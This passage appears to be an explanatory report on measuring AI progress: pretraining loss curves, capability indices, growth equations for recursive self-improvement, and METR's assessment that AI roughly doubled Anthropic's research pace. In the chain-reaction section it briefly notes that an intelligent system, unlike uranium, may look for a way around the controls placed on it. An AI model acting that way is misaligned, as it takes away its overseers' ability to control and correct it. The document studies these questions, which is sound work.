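The choice of code as the test text has drawn more criticism. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Recent models train on more code than older ones, so they might predict code better without having improved as much at other things. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on code, web text and miscellaneous writing, all newer than the models' training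 data. Models that predicted one kind of text well generally predicted the others well too, and the choice of text made little difference to the results. This makes the objection less serious, but OpenAI may have changed its mix of training data more than the developers of these models did.

Better training data is also a source of progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the public training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, so the relative gains from data and methods may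 differ for frontier models. Patel and Han judged the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, not by their loss on one fixed text, because that loss depends partly on how closely the training data resembles the text. This problem also affects OpenAI's curve.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see a plot of loss against training compute, which would separate some of these causes. If all the models lay on a single curve, more compute would explain OpenAI's speedup. If the newer models had lower losses than the older models' curve predicts for their compute, better methods or data would be responsible. Neither result would show how much AI models helping with research contributed. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing,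 could come as early as 2027. But a curve that steepened in early 2026 doesn't show that such a burst has begun.

### Anthropic's curve

If the whole field had found a faster way to improve pretraining, other companies' losses should show a similar break. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Loss falls throughout the period. Techkoll reports METR's view that it seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss was already declining before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This would fit with OpenAI having fallen behind in pretraining and then caught up, though it leaves some acceleration at Anthropic unexplained. The companies used different test texts, so the two curves can't be used to tell which company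 has the better base models.

Kaplan values loss as a research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He has reservations because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to Techkoll, Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability on measures such as ECI but barely changed loss. If loss were used to limit development, as some propose, companies could therefore keep improving their models by other means.

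Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. At the reasoning-model trend of 14 ECI points a year, that 22-point gain is more than a year and a half of progress, none of which would appear on a loss curve. Ivanov points out that an extremely capable model could also have an infinite loss on ordinary text. This would happen if it never produced the letter Z, because it would give zero probability to something that occurs in the text.

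### Why the capability indices show no matching break

METR found no break in early 2026 in either ECI or its own METR Capability Index (MCI), although a sevenfold change in one measure of progress should have some effect on the others. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict a single one.

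Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, with no chance to reason first. On most of the tests behind the indices, a model can write a long chain of reasoning, try a solution and revise it. Two models with the same loss may differ greatly in how much this helps them. Better use of output tokens can therefore raise ECI and MCI while loss stays the same, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. METR suggests that the balance between lowering loss and using output tokens better has shifted over time at OpenAI. Its note presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

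How large a break the indices should show depends on how much of the earlier progress came from falling loss. Call that share s. If a given fall in loss is always worth the same number of points, and the other sources of progress continue at their old speed, then

new speed ÷ old speed = 7.1·s + (1 − s) = 1 + 6.1·s

Ivanov estimated s for open-weight models using 19 reasoning models with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with equal loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. Progress outside pretraining loss therefore accounted for 52%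 of that gain (95% interval 35 to 75%), and lower loss accounted for the rest.

If s had been one half at OpenAI, the company's speed on ECI should have quadrupled in February 2026, and nobody observed anything like that. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to closed models, and OpenAI's flat loss before 2026 is a good reason to think it doesn't. A share of one tenth is more plausible for those years. It would raise speed by a factor of 1.6, from 14 to about 22.5 points a year. If a model was on the trend line in February, its successors would then have been more than 4 points above the line by the start of September and about 6 points above it by mid-November. The November figure roughly matches GPT-6.2 Astra, but in September no public model was above the line.

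METR's hypothesis could explain why overall progress didn't speed up over the summer. If s is one tenth, pretraining's contribution rises from 1.4 to about 10 points a year, so for the total to stay at 14, all other progress must slow from 12.6 points a year to about 4. That slowdown would fit dprkay's suspicion that reinforcement learning now uses too much of the training budget to double again, but it would have to coincide with the speedup in pretraining. The data can't confirm this, because nobody has published a separate measure of how well each model uses output tokens.

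The timing of earlier speed-ups also suggests that changes in loss and ECI have had different causes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2024 onward) separates the ECI records by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The field as a whole did not speed up twice, because Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and then took the lead. OpenAI's speed-up on ECI came more than a year before its speed-up on loss, while its base models were hardly improving. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later speed-up was a delayed version of the same gain from reinforcement learning, not the result of AI help with research.

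### From lower loss to new abilities

The rate at which new abilities appear depends on how closely their loss thresholds are spaced as well as on how fast loss falls, so even a perfectly measured loss curve would not be enough to determine it. Suppose one stretch of the loss scale contains 500 thresholds per nat and the next contains 50. At the old rate of 0.022 nats a year, a model's falling loss would bring 11 new abilities a year in the first stretch. At 0.156 nats a year, it would bring 78 in the first stretch and about 8 in the second. If OpenAI's loss had left the first stretch just as it began to fall seven times as fast, new abilities would have appeared at about 8 a year instead of 11, even though pretraining had accelerated.

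Nobody has worked out where these thresholds lie for frontier models. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, as saying that no one predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale. A company can use its loss curve to forecast how good its next base model's predictions will be on average, but it has to test the model to find out what it can do.

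## How a new ability can speed up AI research

A new ability changes the speed of progress, and not just its level, if it helps build the next model. In an early description of how this could happen, the British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and soon afterwards one at the level of "the baby Newton". They teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage.

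In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

Good showed how machines could take over the research, but his conclusion also requires each round of improvement to come sooner than the one before, which he didn't show. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress might slow down even if AI took over all the work of human researchers, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or research could run short of something that AI can't supply. They reserve the term "self-sustaining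 acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

### A chain reaction

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained the missing premise by analogy to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite bricks in Chicago in 1942. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out without a supply of fresh neutrons, and if k is above 1, it grows by itself. In the analogy, k corresponds to m, the number of further abilities that each new ability brings within reach.

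Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile step by step. After each step but the last, the neutron level rose once and then levelled off. After the last step, k was 1.0006, and the level kept doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. Although k was barely above 1, the level doubled 14 times, growing by a factor of about 16,000.

The reaction was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged with a delay. The prompt neutrons, which emerge at once, had a k of 0.9946 and couldn't have sustained the reaction alone. If their k had been 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. The pace of a feedback loop therefore depends on both how long each cycle takes and how much growth it produces.

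Yudkowsky says that he intends no argument by analogy. Uranium doesn't push the rod back out, whereas an intelligent system may look for a way around an obstacle. Fermi had also calculated in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical, and nobody understands AI well enough to do the same. Yudkowsky uses k to sort opinions about what self-improving AI would do:

- With k below 1, progress fizzles out. In one version, w units of work bring an improvement of only log w. An AI that puts in 1,000 units gains 6.91, and if it adds that gain to its effort, it gains 6.915 the next time.
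- With k close to 1, AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its gains, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted an economy that doubles every month to every year.
- With k well above 1 for fast improvements, such as changes to its own software, an AI improves itself many times before anyone can build a new chip factory.

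Yudkowsky supports the last view with human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently didn't require exponentially more effort. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also indirect, since natural selection and programmers search for improvements in very different ways. Data on software research are more direct evidence.

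### From an ability to a better model

When a model gains an ability that is useful in AI research, researchers can use it to develop better training methods, data or code. Developers then use these to train a more capable model, which may have further abilities that are useful in research, so the cycle can repeat.

Many new abilities do not speed up AI research, because it has little use for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging code, where AI agents have made their clearest gains. AI systems can also draw graphs and find patterns across experiments, and in some cases they predict better than human experts which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark. There is little data on how well they monitor large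 training runs, which can need quick decisions when something goes wrong. Because most benchmarks test software engineering, a jump in a benchmark score may leave the rest of the research process unchanged.

If an ability helps, the effect can be large because software is easy to copy. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that if AI systems matched human experts at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of people. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this AI workforce would grow a hundredfold in months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

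Other technologies have also helped improve themselves. For example, better chips run better programs for designing chips. In those cases, people still did most of the work of developing each new generation. AI could take over a growing share of that work, so each improvement would speed up more of the process.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed adds to the evidence on each link in the loop. The link from capability to research labour now looks much stronger to him, because useful labour grew a great deal while ECI rose by about two years' worth of progress. He is only slightly more confident that extra labour raises total research effort, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the gain later. The link from research effort back to capability looks a bit stronger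 to him.

Davidson adds that the recent speed-up would still be evidence for a strong loop even if AI contributed little labour to it. If hiring and experiments didn't grow faster either, ordinary research must have been more productive than expected, which would make the last link stronger. He concludes that whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation "could still go either way".

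### When help becomes worth having

Help with research is worth little until it is reliable enough to delegate to. Suppose a task takes a researcher eight hours by hand. Explaining it to an AI agent and checking the result takes one hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher has to do the whole task anyway. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the researcher spends an average of

1 + 8 × (1 − p) hours

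on the task.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.6 hours | none (slower than by hand) |
| 12.5% | 8.0 hours | 1.0 |
| 26% | 6.9 hours | 1.2 |
| 50% | 5.0 hours | 1.6 |
| 76% | 2.9 hours | 2.7 |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | 5.7 |

Raising an agent's success rate from 0 to 12% doesn't speed up research, because a sensible researcher still wouldn't use the agent. Raising it from 76 to 95% adds more speed than all the earlier progress combined. If checking the agent's work took four hours instead of one, the agent would have to succeed half the time before it helped at all, and it could at most double the researcher's speed.

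This resembles the way an all-or-nothing score turns steady improvement into a sudden ability, but here the pass mark depends on how much is lost when an attempt fails, rather than on a test designer's choice. Working alone for longer matters for a similar reason. If an agent can work unattended for hours instead of needing attention every few minutes, its user is free to start several more.

The best illustration comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026), which reports how many lines of code each of the company's engineers merged into its codebase per day. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, although language models improved enormously and engineers could already copy short pieces of code from a chatbot. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. In the second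 quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before the agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025.

Both bends came when engineers could delegate more, as one would expect from the arithmetic. The timing doesn't prove that delegation caused them, since engineers were also learning to use the tools and may have changed what they worked on. Lines of code also measure quantity, and Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Neither number measures how much faster the models themselves were improving.

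Anthropic's other figures suggest which parts of research are ready to delegate. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks, as judged by another Claude model, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. If the times in the table applied to those tasks, the speed-up would have risen from 1.2 to 2.7. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite a similar rise in a later Anthropic figure. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

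The largest gain came on a task with the fixed goal of making a small AI model's training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 sped it up about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't carry over to real training runs, so the comparison between models is more informative than either number alone.

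Claude has also run a research project from start to finish. The question was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and the score was how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability was closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

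Models' judgement about what to do next seems to lag behind. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a bad next step, and asked models to propose one from the same starting point. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%, but in 127 other cases, where the human's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

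Anthropic argues that weak judgement needn't stop the loop, because most AI progress is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, while new designs as important as the transformer arrive years apart. If people do only the small share of the work that involves choosing a direction, each can direct far more research than before. This argument supports a large increase in speed, but possibly only a one-time increase.

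### The growth equation

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on a race between growing research effort and increasingly difficult problems. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes the race with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. Let S be software efficiency, measured as the amount of research work that AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then

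growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. At 0.6 they make it about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24% for the same amount of effort.

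Once AI does all the research, effort depends on efficiency. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling about every nine months. In the equation, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives the results in months for λ = 0.6 and three values of β.

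| | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Third doubling | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.9 |
| Sixth doubling | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 | 6.0 | 20.9 |
| All ten together | 34.8 | 60.0 | 121 |

The three courses are hard to tell apart at first, because they are less than two months apart after two doublings. After ten doublings, when software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start, the slowest course has taken more than seven years longer than the fastest.

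With r at 1.5, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings take 6/(1 − 0.87), or about 46 months. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely efficient after about 46 months. The fortieth doubling would take less than a day and make software a trillion times as efficient as at the start. The same sum gives a finite date for time horizons whose doubling time keeps shrinking.

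Such a result suggests that the equation stops describing the world before that point. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain one reason in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at the same time, so with enough AI researchers it would give unlimited progress in five minutes. But experiments take time, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A large training run can now last three months or more, which is as long as the whole sixth doubling takes in the fastest column. Economists also built the equation for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it where research effort multiplies many times in a few years.

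The value of r also changes. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, compare AI with the growth of the human population. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, and later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and also invented better ways to farm, so r was above 1 for a long time. But the population now grows far more slowly than it would if the doubling time had kept getting shorter. The equation can be right about the early doublings but must be wrong about the last ones, because r falls below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect any acceleration to be one part of an S-shaped curve.

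The value of r also doesn't determine by itself how fast progress accelerates. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling is only 7% shorter than the last, and the doublings take a finite total of 90 months instead of 46. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else slowed it. The example in the table has an r in the same range but takes 42 months to reach a tenfold pace. An estimate of r therefore bears on whether progress would accelerate, but forecasting the date also requires λ, β and the starting speed.

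### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the research. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the growth rate in the equation stays constant only if the effect of more effort exactly cancels the effect of harder problems. It follows that

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

The central estimates below come from Epoch AI's analysis, some of them as Davidson and colleagues report them.

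| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

The chess figure is based on the best data. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish test every proposed change and estimate how much it improves play. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests to measure effort. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1. For the other kinds of software, the researchers had only one average rate of progress over several years, which they compared with the number of people publishing in the field. None of those estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1.

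Some of the figures also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The argument for a loop depends on software needing less computing power to run, so that more AI researchers can work at once. The estimate for image recognition measures the computing power needed for training instead. Epoch AI concluded that its results were consistent with a loop strong enough to accelerate through software alone, but weren't strong evidence for one.

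Ho and Whitfill added language models and again found a central value above 1 when they used published papers to measure effort. But counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which were largely inspired by work on images. They therefore tried a measure based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field grew about threefold. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of about 0.96. This measure leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers, whose numbers probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise r. However, if experiments can't expand along with AI labour, Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates should fall to about a third,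 well below 1.

The value may also be higher, because the equation treats better software only as a way to run more AI researchers, when it can also make each of them more capable. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that allows for this and for limited computing power. It gives a value of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson's review of the evidence gives a range of 0.5 to 2. The estimates cluster around the threshold for sustained acceleration, so a small error could reverse the answer. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, which is hard to improve on with so little data.

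### Before full automation

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so a gain in software efficiency raises research effort by less than the equation assumes. A small change to the equation shows how new abilities can strengthen the loop. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency raises effective research effort by h%, where h is 1 under full automation and close to 0 if AI is no help. Growth then speeds up if

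r · h > 1

If r is 1.5, progress accelerates only when h exceeds two-thirds. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4 again, and h at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 7% longer than the one before. If a new generation of models then becomes reliable enough to take over more of the work, raising h to 0.9, each doubling takes 9% less time than the one before. In this case emergence causes acceleration because the new ability strengthens the loop. But if β were 0.8, and r therefore 0.75, growth would still fade after the same jump in h, though more slowly, with each doubling taking 20% longer than the one before instead of 41%.

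Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition in quantities that companies could measure. They use elasticities, the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. Acceleration sustains itself if the total effect of efficiency on the rate of new improvements exceeds 1. Using data available in September 2026, they calculate that each extra point on ECI would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for this to happen. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared.

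At 14 points a year, a 9% gain in research productivity per point compounds to a factor of 3.3 in a year, while a 15% gain per point would compound to 7.1. By this estimate, the feedback loop was already substantial but not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. The 9% figure is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out reaching the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

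The loop could also accelerate without much effect outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising training code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. If AI research depends mainly on narrow capabilities, models could improve at it much faster than at other work.

### Slower loops through chips and revenue

AI can also improve the hardware it runs on. Davidson and colleagues consider a chip technology loop, in which AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Past data suggest an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research, or about 3 if human thought accounts for 60% of those inputs. They double this because better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, then reduce it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. They settle on "comfortably above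 1" because experts believe current chip designs are nearing fundamental limits, and they give this loop a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration on its own.

Making more chips is a separate loop, and it needs physical labour. If robots could do all the work of building chip factories, twice as many robots could build twice as many factories. Any improvement in the robots themselves would then push r above 1, unless raw materials became much harder to extract. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of sustained acceleration from this loop at 80%. They estimate 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% for all three loops, because the values of r add up when loops operate together. They call these very rough judgements, and the figures leave out regulation and other human limits.

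Another loop runs through revenue. A more capable model earns more, which pays for more computing power and data, and these help to produce a still more capable model. One weak link can limit this loop, as the rule for elasticities shows. Suppose that 1% more capability brings 0.8% more revenue, that spending on computing power rises in proportion, and that 1% more computing power raises capability by 0.3%. The loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 1 × 0.3, or 0.24. It couldn't sustain acceleration alone, but it could help the software loop by relieving a shortage of computing power.

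The software loop runs much faster than the hardware loop, because developers can use better software in the next round of research almost immediately, whereas new chips usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. A model that suddenly became excellent at designing chips would add to the computing power available for AI research only once factories had made the chips it designed. In Fermi's reactor, the prompt neutrons fell just short of sustaining the reaction and the delayed ones made up the difference, so the reaction grew at the pace of the delayed neutrons. Similarly, if the software loop is slightly too weak by itself and hardware makes up the difference, AI progress could accelerate over years instead of months.

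## How much AI already speeds up AI research

Researcher uplift is how many times more work a human researcher gets done with AI help, and research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress becomes. The speed-up can be much smaller than the uplift because progress also needs computing power, which more productive researchers don't supply. A company whose researchers get ten times as much done may be improving its models only twice as fast.

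### METR's assessment at Anthropic

The fullest evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that the pace there had roughly doubled. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their effort was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR relied on records and interviews and didn't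 ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

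The factor falls to 1.4 when the fit includes all developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Part of the gap could also be due to Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. METR lists an unusually slow earlier rate as one way it could be wrong.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for most of the increase by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. METR calls this a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another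 said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Taken literally, METR's two central figures imply that AI speeds up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.7. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and 2 divided by 1.2 is about 1.7.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these figures. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged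 that the redactions made them harder to verify.

The hidden evidence may be stronger than the AECI fit, but METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question.

METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". The public assessment doesn't include speed-up estimates for individual stages of training or forecasts for future models. METR also says the link between benchmark progress and broader real-world ability is uncertain, and that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already solve most of the tasks.

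### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold's two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capability progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs.

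In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

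In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its investor prospectus that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amendment of 10 November, in which the company said it had now done so. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was unsure. Zinner considers the two statements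 compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it adds little independent support for METR's figure. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, interprets the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That interpretation is correct only if the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025 was as high as Anthropic's best sustained rate before AI helped much. If the rate was higher in an earlier period, METR's factor of two would be smaller when measured against that period.

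### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that to double the pace of progress, AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold. Each of her argument's three steps adds an assumption.

She begins by measuring capability as effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the speed of progress is then the sum of two growth rates, a for algorithms and c for training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate and only algorithms speed up, by a factor x, overall progress doubles when

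x·a + c = 2(a + c)

which gives

x = 2 + c/a

Algorithms must now improve three times as fast as before if they used to contribute as much as training compute, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to contribute twice as much. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from the computing power they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, in the form that economists call a Cobb–Douglas function:

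speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment compute^½

If experiment compute also follows its previous trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives the range of 4 to 9.

The last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. In the past, growing staff and computing power made up for this and kept progress steady. When progress runs twice as fast, researchers also use up the easy ideas twice as fast, while the number of researchers still grows at its old rate. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift is about 10. She compares this to living ten days for every day that passes outside. That is more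 than giving every researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The amount the last step adds depends on r, the returns to research. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, roughly the field's recent rate, and have improved at twice that speed for six months. They are then 1.7 times as efficient as they would have been at the normal rate. If speed is proportional to research effort and r is 1, keeping up the doubled pace takes 1.7 times as much effort as it did at the start. Experiment compute doesn't contribute to this increase, so labour has to grow threefold (the square of 1.7), and the original uplift of 4 becomes 12. If r is 2, the uplift becomes about 7.

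So a tenfold uplift is reasonable if the speed of algorithmic progress has doubled, but not if it has tripled. At triple speed, the same six months with r at 1 would raise the required uplift from 9 to 81, and even with r at 2 it would reach 27. The required uplift would stay near 10 only if the acceleration were very recent or if the difficulty of finding new ideas were rising slowly.

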